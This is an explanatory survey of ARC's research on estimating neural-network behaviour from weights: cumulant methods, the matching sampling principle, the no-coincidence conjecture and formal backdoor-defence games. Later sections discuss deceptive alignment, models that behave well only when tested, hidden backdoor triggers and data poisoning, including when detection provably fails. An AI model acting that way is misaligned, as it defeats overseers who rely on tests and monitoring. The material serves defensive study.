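AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) then changed the networks to width 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, the same as in ARC's tests with four layers at width 256. If the conjecture about depth is right, the change reduces the third-order error by a factor of about 500.

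The change reversed the result. 504aldo, who was ranked about tenth in September, reported a score roughly 200 times better than pure sampling, with an estimator that used a quarter of a compute budget equal to 65,536 forward passes. ARC's factorised third-order algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the budget, so 504aldo compressed the contributions from earlier layers. Keeping only the contributions from the four most recent layers made the error about 50 times larger, so non-Gaussianity that arises early in the network still affects the output.

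504aldo also found a way to include part of the fourth-order cumulants with almost no extra computation. Most of the relevant part was close to the covariance matrix multiplied by a single number for each layer. Adding it halved the error, although nobody has explained why the relationship holds. 504aldo fitted these numbers on random networks of the contest's shape, so they may not work for other networks.

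### Random formulas, half-spaces and permanents

The same approach works for some averages that don't come from deep networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers products of many simple random factors. Three examples are:

- **Half-spaces.** Each factor is 1 if a Gaussian input lies on the positive side of a random plane through the origin, and 0 otherwise. The average of the product is the probability that every unit in a random ReLU layer is switched on.
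- **Random 3-CNF formulas.** Each factor is 1 if a random clause is true. The average over all assignments is the share that satisfies the formula.
- **Permanents.** A random table of 0s and 1s records which of n workers can do which of n jobs. The average over all ways of giving each worker a different job is the share in which everybody can do the job they get. Multiplied by the total number of ways, this gives the table's permanent.

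A clause with three different variables is false for one in eight assignments, so an obvious first guess for the share of assignments that satisfy a formula with k such clauses is (7/8)^k. This is usually slightly off because clauses share variables. For (x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃), it gives 76.6%, while the true share is 75%.

ARC's method multiplies in one clause at a time. The product so far is a function of the whole assignment, and storing it exactly could take 2ⁿ numbers for n variables. So after each multiplication, the method simplifies the function, keeping the parts likely to affect the final average. Linear algebra can identify those parts in advance because the remaining clauses come from a known distribution. Cumulant propagation follows the same general procedure, but it works through layers instead of clauses and keeps cumulants.

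For half-spaces and 3-CNF formulas, these methods roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. For permanents of 0/1 matrices, they fall further short of sampling. If the entries are 1 and −1 instead, matching sampling is trivial because the terms in the permanent are uncorrelated. The methods don't give a fast way to count satisfying assignments exactly, since they are designed only to achieve about the same error as sampling.

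### Problems that stay hard on random inputs

Some problems are about as hard on a typical random input as on the worst one. In 2017, Marshall Ball, Alon Rosen, Manuel Sabin and Prashant Nalini Vasudevan showed how to construct such problems, starting from Orthogonal Vectors, which is itself easy on random lists of 0s and 1s.

They replaced the yes/no question with a polynomial. If u and v are vectors with d entries, all 0 or 1, the product of the d factors 1 − uᵢvᵢ is 1 when the vectors are orthogonal and 0 otherwise. The polynomial is the sum of these products over all pairs from two lists of q vectors, so it counts the orthogonal pairs. It is also defined when the entries are integers modulo a prime p, and the hard problem is to compute it for random entries of this kind. If p is larger than q², the polynomial's value modulo p determines the count for the original lists.

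Suppose an algorithm computes the polynomial quickly for most random entries. We can use it on any lists X, however carefully somebody chose them:

1. Pick random lists Y of the same size and form X + Y, X + 2Y, X + 3Y and so on, modulo p. Each of these on its own is completely random and reveals nothing about X.
2. Run the algorithm on 2d + 1 of them.
3. Along this line, the answer is a polynomial of degree at most 2d in the multiplier t, so 2d + 1 correct values determine it. Its value at t = 0 is the answer for X.

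For p = 11 and a single pair of one-entry vectors, u = 1 and v = 1, the correct answer is 1 − 1 × 1 = 0, since the vectors aren't orthogonal. If the random entries are 3 and 5, the three points are (4, 6), (7, 0) and (10, 5), and the answers modulo 11 are 10, 1 and 6. For a polynomial of degree 2, the value at t = 0 is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. This is 30 − 3 + 6 = 33, which is 0 modulo 11.

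If the algorithm is wrong on a small share of random inputs, a few extra points and an error-correcting code can correct the mistakes. The vectors can be short, with d at most a power of log q, so the extra work is small. An algorithm that took q^1.9 steps on random entries would therefore solve every instance of Orthogonal Vectors in about the same number of steps, which the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture rules out. The four researchers also built such a polynomial for 3SUM, but that result relied on the 3SUM conjecture, which has since been refuted.

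This argument doesn't contradict the results on random networks because two of its steps fail for them. It requires the answer to be a polynomial in the random data, and a ReLU network's average output isn't a polynomial in its weights. The average output is a polynomial if the activations are quadratic, but the argument then needs very accurate estimates. Arithmetic modulo a prime hides X perfectly, whereas a designed set of real-valued weights is hidden among Gaussian ones only if it makes up a tiny part of the mixture. If that part is 1%, extrapolating from such mixtures to the designed network multiplies errors by roughly 100 for each degree of the polynomial. With three quadratic hidden layers, the polynomial has degree 15, so the errors grow by a factor of around 10³⁰. Wu and colleagues' estimates are far from accurate enough for that.

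Randomness in part of a network isn't enough to make its average output easy to estimate. A network could compute a cryptographic hash with a random key stored in its weights. Its connections would not be random, and many units would depend on only a few others, so their inputs would be far from Gaussian. Sampling would probably be close to the best possible method, for the same informal reason as with an ordinary hash. Cumulant propagation works when all the weights are independent and each one has little influence. Training makes weights depend on one another, and ARC expects that this can make specific high-order cumulants, which its current algorithm drops, much more important.

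## Estimating trained networks with the help of an explanation

If training makes some high-order cumulants large, an estimator that uses only the weights may have no quick way to identify them. ARC proposes also giving the estimator an explanation of the structure that training put into the weights.

Knowing the structure behind an event can greatly reduce the computation needed to estimate its probability. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that happens exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Its probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

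Only the estimator has to use an explanation, so it could be as long as the network's weights and just as incomprehensible to people.

### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that, with the right explanation, an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. It concerns networks with two inputs, a context c and a further input x, both strings of bits. The task is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. In the hospital, c could be the first 50 answers on the form and x the other 50. The conjecture has five parts:

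1. Every architecture has a single estimator, which receives the weights, an explanation, a context and a tolerance ε.
2. Every setting of the weights has an explanation whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. The same explanation must work for every ε, and it can't depend on c.
3. The estimator takes at most on the order of 1/ε² forward passes' worth of time, like sampling with 1/ε² inputs.
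4. On average over random contexts, its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output over x, which is also what sampling achieves.
5. The estimator is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure.

Without the context, the estimator could copy the average output from the explanation. With 50 answers as context, there are 2⁵⁰ different averages, far too many to list in an explanation the size of the hospital's network.

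The error only has to be small on average over contexts, since some contexts may be too hard. For example, a network could treat c as a program and run it. The explanation can't depend on c, so it can't describe that program's structure.

### What "mechanistic" means

Without the word "mechanistic", the principle is trivial, because ordinary sampling meets all the other requirements with an empty explanation, at least on average over its random choices. Requiring a deterministic estimator wouldn't help much, because for moderate ε the explanation could be a list of test inputs that happen to be representative. The principle therefore depends on a term that ARC hasn't formally defined.

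ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) offers the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose the explanation gives no reason to expect any dangerous doses, and the estimator then runs the hospital's network on 100 forms, all of which lead to dangerous doses. Sampling would put the probability of a dangerous dose near 100%. A mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2¹⁰⁰, because it counts only the forms it has checked. If the network does give everyone a dangerous dose, the estimator needs an explanation of why before it can raise its estimate.

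This rule makes the estimator seem unreasonable here, but it is useful if a model behaves well only when someone is testing it. Samples from the tests would be misleading, but a mechanistic estimator never assumes they are representative. The rule also applies to parts of the network, so a correlation between two hidden units on a sample of inputs doesn't count as evidence about other inputs. The estimator may still choose at random which inputs to check.

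### Why an explanation should be enough

Suppose a network has 100 yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. A rough calculation from the weights gives an estimate that it outputs "yes" 50% of the time, but the true figure is 49%. Sampling can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. If the outputs were independent coin flips, the share of "yes" outputs over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs would typically differ from one half by less than one part in 10¹⁵, so the gap can't be chance. ARC concludes that some structure in the network must be responsible, and that an explanation could identify it.

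For example, the network might use the same input twice. If we treat the two halves of "(x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃)" as independent, we estimate that it is true 1/16 of the time. The correct answer is 1/8, because both halves contain x₂. With an explanation that includes the shared input, we can correct the estimate without running the network.

Alternatively, the output might depend on only ten of the inputs. These have 1,024 combinations, and a 49% share is unremarkable among 1,024 coin flips. The explanation then only has to list the ten inputs, and the estimator can run all 1,024 combinations. If it has time for just 512, it assumes that half of the others give "yes". Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. Even a perfect explanation gives only a small advantage when the remaining uncertainty is unstructured, which is why the principle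 requires the estimator only to match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

The argument also depends on explanations being short. ARC expects this because it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more independent structure than its description has room for. But a short description may take a long time to unpack. ARC's example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed completely determine its weights, but recovering the weights from them means repeating the training. ARC currently guesses that an explanation should be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

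### Finding the explanation

An explanation is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version of the principle, which says that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm. The explaining algorithm gets the same random seed, so it can follow the whole training run, and it takes at most a constant factor longer than training. The estimation error has to match that of sampling only on average over training runs and contexts.

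By the earlier count of two and a half forward passes per training input, training a language model on 10 trillion tokens takes about as much computation as 25 trillion passes. If explaining the model takes exactly as long as training it, and people then run it on 250 trillion tokens, the explanation adds 10% to the computation used to run it. Each estimate takes up to 1/ε² additional passes.

The explaining algorithm tracks training because the finished weights may not be enough to find an explanation. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be obfuscated, which means rewritten so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Someone could obfuscate a network in the same way, but an algorithm with access to the network's structure before it was hidden could still record it.

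The lower bound of Feischl and colleagues is consistent with the matching sampling principle, because it rules out error exponents above 1/2 for worst-case networks and matching sampling requires only 1/2. The bound also concerns algorithms that are given only the weights. Each of their hard networks encodes a formula, and the network's average output is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies that formula. If the explanation includes such an assignment, one forward pass is enough to show that the average is above zero. So an estimator with an explanation could beat sampling on these networks without contradicting SETH or the hypotheses that replace it.

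The problem becomes hard again when someone has to find the assignment. If an algorithm could quickly find a good explanation from the weights alone, combining it with the estimator would give a fast method that needs no outside help, and the lower bound would apply to that method.

The "train and explain" version avoids this problem by limiting training too. If the training algorithm first chose an assignment and then built a formula that it satisfies, the explaining algorithm had access to that assignment. If training produced a formula without having a satisfying assignment, the explaining algorithm may not find one either, but it only has to match sampling on average over such formulas.

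ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* treats finding explanations as a search problem. If we had a formal test of how good an explanation is, a computer could search for explanations that score well, much as training searches for weights. But an easily computed score doesn't guarantee an easy search. In satisfiability, for example, it is easy to count the clauses that an assignment satisfies, but it can be hard to find an assignment that satisfies them all.

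### Unverified explanations

A false explanation can lead to a wrong estimate, so ideally the estimator would check the explanation. ARC estimates that checking it would multiply the running time by the number of weights.

Suppose a network has 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, so there are 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible settings. Suppose also that each setting behaves like an unrelated random function of 30 yes/no inputs. The share of inputs that give "yes" is typically within about 0.0015 percentage points of 50%, but in the most extreme of the 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ networks, the share would be about 0.23 points away. This gap exists only because someone picked an unusual setting, so the network's structure can't explain it.

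An explanation can include the claim that the share is 0.23 points too low. To confirm this, the estimator would have to run the network on nearly all of the 2³⁰ (about a billion) inputs. Sampling reaches an error of 0.23 points with about 48,000 runs, so checking the claim takes about 22,000 times as long. The factor is proportional to the number of bits in the weights, as is the overhead of replacing random samples with a fixed list.

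ARC thinks this factor is too large to be practical, so it accepts explanations that the estimator can't verify. In the "train and explain" version, the guarantee comes from having run the right explaining algorithm. That algorithm has access to the training process, so if many settings were tried and an unlucky one was kept, the explanation can include this. But a regulator who receives the weights and the explanation from a company would need separate assurance that the company ran the algorithm honestly. Cryptographic proofs like those used to check a network's output could provide this in principle, but producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the algorithm itself.

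### Compact proofs

Some explanations of very small networks can be fully verified. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a trade-off between the length of a proof and the strength of its bound on the network's accuracy. Running the network on every possible list gives the exact accuracy but makes the longest proof. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, proofs that use more of the network's structure give a better bound for the same length. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, running the network on every list means checking about 17 million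 cases, while a proof whose length grows with the cube of the number of possible values requires checking roughly 260,000.

However, the bounds got looser as the proofs got shorter. A proof has to allow for the worst way a network's parts could interact, even if their effects mostly cancel in practice. ARC estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network by approximating these interactions instead of bounding them. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but it came without a guarantee. ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks.

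A 2024 follow-up by Chun Hei Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied transformers that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The researchers found that the ReLU layer in such a network approximates the area under a curve, with each hidden unit contributing one thin rectangle. Since the exact area is known, they could bound the layer's error in a number of steps proportional to its number of weights, whereas the obvious way to check the layer is to run it on every pair of numbers.

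### Networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The goal is to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Best estimate from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
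| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Needs far less computation than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Doesn't match sampling |

The smallest network's output is linear in each of six regions. In two of them, the network is accurate only if it gives the two numbers almost equal weight, and the weights agree to about one part in 2,048. Simple geometry then gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs. But the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the approach doesn't extend to larger networks.

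ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 hidden units do in the network with 432 parameters. One unit stores the largest number up to the previous step, and another stores how far the newest number exceeds it. If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the two units hold 0 and 3, then 3 and 0, then 3 and 2, so their sum is always the largest number so far. Using similar ideas, ARC hand-built a network that has 22 hidden units and is 99% accurate. Most of the trained network's other units have dense connections that ARC couldn't disentangle, and it didn't manage to use its partial understanding to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

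Sampling is hard to beat because these networks take so little computation to run. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 6,000 operations, and about 450 runs estimate its accuracy to within one percentage point. To beat sampling, an estimator has to match that precision in under three million operations, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. ARC has posed this as an open challenge and would regard success as a major breakthrough, even though a 70-billion-parameter model is about 160 million times larger than this network.

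ARC also has a stricter standard for a complete explanation, which it calls surprise accounting. The total surprise is the number of bits that the explanation had to get right, plus the bits of surprise that remain given the explanation. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits, one for each combination. The last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, and noticing this lowers the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other half, so the OR of the two is always true. Describing this pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise, so the total falls to 23 bits.

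An explanation is complete if its total surprise is no more than the bits of optimisation used to produce the behaviour. For the smallest network in the table, the total surprise is about 40 bits, which ARC considers plausible for a complete explanation.

### Rare outputs and partly trained networks

In ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied small transformer language models. They tried to estimate how often a model ranks a particular token first on prompts from a given distribution, when this happens too rarely to show up in a sample.

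They compared two approaches. Importance sampling searches for prompts that make the token more likely, samples them more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values and uses it to estimate the probability of events that never occurred in the sample. Both did better than ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did best. This was discouraging for ARC, because activation extrapolation is closer to mechanistic estimation. Importance sampling also has to find inputs that cause the behaviour, which may be impossible if somebody has hidden them. The team then moved to theory and simpler networks, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*.

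One of these simpler cases is a network with a very wide random hidden layer, trained output weights and a final nonlinear function. Without the final function, the average could easily be computed one hidden unit at a time. The function makes the average depend on the distribution of the sum entering it, and training can make the high-order cumulants of that sum large.

ARC's approach is to approximate the sum by a polynomial in the inputs and store the polynomial's coefficients in the explanation. The coefficients fit if the hidden layer is wider than 1/ε², the number of samples to match. An infinite series then gives the cumulants. In 2025, ARC could approximate this series by brute force if the hidden layer was vastly wider than the input, but was still looking for an efficient method for narrower hidden layers. By 2026, ARC still didn't fully understand any nontrivial problem in which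 an explanation has to convey structure.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The matching sampling principle relies on the idea that if something is too unlikely to have happened by chance, there is a reason for it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed this as an informal principle about mathematics. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (Neyman, 2025) turns it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs.

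In a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of these inputs would have about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would expect about 1,024 such cases, and the probability of having none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits have none, such as the circuit that flips every bit.

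The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, there is an explanation of polynomial length that the verifier accepts.
- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that the verifier accepts.

If the conjecture used 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most complexity theorists think that's false. The remaining 1% allows the verifier to accept a good reason that falls short of a proof. For example, if a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest, the probability of the coincidence is about 37%. The verifier must accept this as a sufficient reason, even though some circuits of this kind don't have the coincidence.

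Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a further assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. If it turned out to be false, ARC might give up on the idea that neural networks always have explanations of this kind.

*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) looks for random neural networks that could replace the circuits. The outputs of such networks on different inputs must be nearly independent, which isn't true of wide ReLU networks. Two inputs with correlation 0 produce values with correlation 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation approaches 1 as more layers follow.

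If we subtract the ReLU's average output, 0.399, correlations shrink with each layer instead. A correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 after one layer, and small correlations shrink by about 27% per layer. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson proved that correlations vanish with depth exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero for inputs drawn from a standard bell curve. The function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, also meets this condition.

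Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The coincidence is that no input made up of 1s and −1s makes every output negative. But this coincidence isn't rare enough for the conjecture to hold as stated. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number that do so is one. If the outputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have no input that makes every output negative, and a verifier can't accept all of these networks while rejecting 99% of networks. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would raise the expected number to 2^(n/2) and should fix the problem. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true.

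### Facts about the world

The most detailed published criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) by David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025. He argues that some behaviour has no explanation inside the network. For example, a language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the training text did, and the weights contain no deeper reason. An explanation of the network therefore has to include some facts without explaining them. But if one of those facts is that the model behaves well whenever someone tests it, the explanation is useless for safety.

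Matolcsi also worries about explaining too much. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached anything relevant to safety.

An ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi was basically right that no realistic application can avoid the first problem. ARC took a bolder position in a longer reply in 2026, and now aims to explain everything a network computes, taking only facts about the input data as given. For example, ARC should be able to deduce how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen. The explanation would cover the whole network, so nobody would have to decide which behaviours to explain, and the estimator would handle unstructured details by running longer.

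The reply also gives a reason why good behaviour in tests wouldn't count as a basic fact. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" takes very few parameters to describe, but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that prefers simple facts should avoid it. This argument seems reasonable, but ARC doesn't plan to test it until ARC can explain networks whose inputs come from a known distribution.

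The hospital's insurer would face the same problem, because it has past patients' forms but no formula for their distribution. ARC proposes to fit a distribution to the forms and then estimate the network's average output over it mechanistically. ARC is willing to learn about patients from samples because nobody has optimised those samples to mislead the insurer, whereas training may have optimised a network to look safe.

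*Returning to ARC* (2026), by ARC's executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely to be right, is that everything a network computes has a good explanation. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. The director estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the programme is going to fail, the director thinks there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

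## Detecting a hidden trigger while the network runs

Even an accurate estimate of average behaviour gives little protection against someone who wants the network to fail on one particular form. Suppose the company that supplied the hospital's network chose the weights so that exactly one of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible forms leads to a lethal dose. This barely changes the frequency of dangerous doses. The hidden change is called a backdoor. In this section, its trigger is the entire form, rather than a pattern that someone can add to any form.

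Inspecting the weights in advance may not help. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some kinds of model no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with full access to the weights. But the hospital only needs to notice when somebody submits that form, before anyone acts on the dose.

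### The defendability game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game concerns a class of functions with yes/no outputs, such as all networks of a certain size that decide whether a patient is allowed a drug.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
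2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f at x*, but on random inputs from the distribution it may disagree with probability at most ε.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender then accepts or rejects.

The defender sees the full description of the function it receives, including any weights, and can see that function's outputs on random inputs. It never sees the other function. It wins if it accepts the original, rejects the backdoored function, or receives an f* that breaks the rules in step 3. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

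The trigger has to be random because otherwise f and f* could swap roles. Suppose every function in the class rejects exactly one form. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an f that rejects only the trigger and an f* that rejects only some other random form. Whichever way the coin lands, the defender gets a function that rejects one random form, together with an unrelated random form, so no method can do better than guessing, even though the class is extremely simple. Drawing the trigger after the attacker has committed to f rules this out.

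### Defence by retraining

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, rules of the form "yes if the patient is older than t" have VC dimension 1. They can give either answer for one patient, but no such rule gives "yes" for the younger of two patients and "no" for the older. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

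Christiano and colleagues proved that, for VC dimension d, the best possible confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below one half. Defence therefore works if ε is much smaller than 1/d, but is no better than guessing if ε is larger than about 1/d.

The upper limit comes from a set of d inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. If all these patterns are equally likely, changing one answer produces another pattern that is just as likely, so the defender can't tell whether an answer was changed.

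To reach the lower limit, the defender predicts what the original function would have answered on the input in question. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs and bases its prediction on the received function's answers to them. With so few samples, there is at least an 80% chance that f and f* agree on all of them, in which case the prediction depends only on the original's behaviour. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if the majority prediction differs from the received function's answer.

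If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each prediction uses about 200,000 samples. With about 920 votes, the defender provably rejects at most 1% of ordinary inputs and misses the trigger at most 3% of the time. Collecting the samples takes about 184 million forward passes, and the prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time. A 1% false alarm rate would be a bigger problem in practice than in the game, where ordinary inputs and triggers are equally likely. Real triggers would be very rare, and a hospital that used the network a billion times could get ten million false alarms.

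For a large language model, d might be roughly 70 billion, and the guarantee would then be better than a coin flip only when ε is below about one in two trillion.

Christiano and colleagues also analysed a method that requires no retraining. It draws one random function from the class, strongly favouring functions that rarely disagree with the one the defender received, and compares the two functions' answers. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. They hope practical versions will take less computation, because the search can start from the weights the defender already has.

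### Learning and defence in polynomial time

A class is efficiently defendable if the defender can win in polynomial time whenever ε is below one divided by some polynomial in the input length and 1/δ. Any efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a close approximation to any function in the class from random examples. The defender uses this algorithm in place of the exponential-time predictor.

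The defender could then train its copies once per network and run all of them on every input. The proof uses 922 copies for a failure rate of 1%, so if each copy were as large as the network, running them all would take about 922 times as much compute as running the network. Fewer copies would probably be enough in practice.

Some classes of functions can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently, at least if functions can consult a shared source of random answers. Consider 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, each with its own random answer to every input. No efficient algorithm can learn them from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a valid f*, and the defender wins by always accepting. In a less trivial version, each function has one listed exception, and the defender checks whether the input is on the list. Christiano and colleagues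 conjecture that, if one-way functions exist, some class of ordinary, efficiently computable functions can also be defended but not learned efficiently. They don't know of a natural example, but suggest logic circuits of logarithmic depth as a candidate.

Under cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time method can defend the class of all polynomial-size logic circuits noticeably better than a coin flip.

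### Counting questions in a decision tree

Decision trees allow a defence that takes far less computation than learning. A decision tree checks one yes/no property of the input at a time, and each result determines the next check, until it reaches a leaf containing the final answer. If the inputs are uniformly random and the tree has few leaves, the defender can count the different checks on the way to the leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

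Suppose the tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the hospital accepts a failure rate of 1%. A leaf reached after k different questions receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. Each leaf with 17 or more questions therefore receives fewer than one input in 100,000, and all such leaves together receive fewer than 1%, so a defender that rejects at 17 questions rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs to the original tree.

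The trigger reaches one leaf after k questions in the original tree and another after k* questions in the backdoored tree. Any input with the same answers to all these questions reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least a share 2^−(k+k*) of all inputs, and the rules allow the trees to disagree on at most a share ε. If ε is below one in ten billion and k is at most 16, as it is at least 99% of the time, then k* must be at least 18, so the defender rejects.

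This check takes as long as one evaluation of the tree, up to a constant factor, and needs no sample runs. The hospital has to evaluate the tree anyway, so it can count the questions as it goes. By contrast, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone. Known algorithms can learn them in polynomial time if they can choose the inputs, but they generally need a number of evaluations at least proportional to n.

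The proof requires the inputs to be uniform, or at least their bits to be independent. Patients' answers are usually correlated, so quite a lot of patients might reach the same leaf even after 20 questions.

Christiano and colleagues call this defence "mechanistic" because it uses how the tree reaches its answer. They hope that similar methods exist for other classes, but even logic formulas are difficult. They report a counterexample to the obvious approach of flagging inputs that give some gate an unusual combination of values. Rewriting the formula first might help.

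### Does this apply to ordinary training?

ARC studies backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it recognises that training is over. Deceptive alignment involves no attacker, but the original function corresponds to a reliably cooperative model, and the trigger corresponds to an input that shows that training is over.

The impossibility result for circuits arguably has little relevance to such models. It concerns the worst case, and ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as the functions in the proof. Trained networks could well be easier to defend than circuits in general.

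On the other hand, researchers still can't explain most of what trained networks compute, so these networks may be obfuscated in a looser sense. The theorem also means that a defence has to use some special property of trained networks beyond their being small enough to run, and nobody has identified one that would be enough.

The positive results don't transfer easily to deceptive models either, because there the trigger depends on the model's own reasoning instead of being random. A similar training process caused the problem, so retraining copies may reproduce it, and the copies would then respond to the trigger as the model does. Mechanistic defences may have an advantage here, since they examine the model's computation directly and don't compare it with a retrained copy's.

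Access to the training process could make a hidden trigger easier to detect. The attacker in the impossibility proof uses secret information, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. A full record of training might give the defender similarly useful information about a trained network, which is one reason ARC wants to build explanations alongside training. ARC has suggested studying a version of the game in which the defender sees the attacker's whole computation. It thinks efficient defence may be possible in that version even in the worst case, but this is unproven.

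A company could falsify the record, so it might have to prove cryptographically that it trained the network as agreed. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026) suggests having an honest party supply the random numbers for training. Even then, the proof wouldn't show that no one had poisoned the training data.

ARC's other idea was to detect mechanistic anomalies, which are inputs where a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. In 2026, an ARC researcher wrote that nobody had turned this into a precise conjecture and that ARC had mostly set it aside for the time being. "Unusual" is hard to define. An honest model may need a new approach in an unprecedented situation, while a model that behaved well only to gain power could betray its users for that same reason.

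### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can only corrupt the training data has fewer options than one who chooses the weights. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) found no earlier defence against data poisoning that had both a guaranteed detection rate and a known polynomial running time.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered triggers that follow a rule, such as a particular writing style. The attacker teaches the model this rule only through the labels of training examples, so a successful training run is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same algorithm and recognise triggers as accurately as the backdoored model does. If a rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way, so the cryptographic limit on defending circuits doesn't apply.

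Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 10,000 poisoned triggers. In the table, accuracy measures how well each side's model separates new triggers from other inputs. Guessing gives 50%. Ranges cover the four models, and single figures are averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position in a list of 16 numbers holds a large value | 86–94% | 85–93% |
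| A secret combination of all 16 numbers | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

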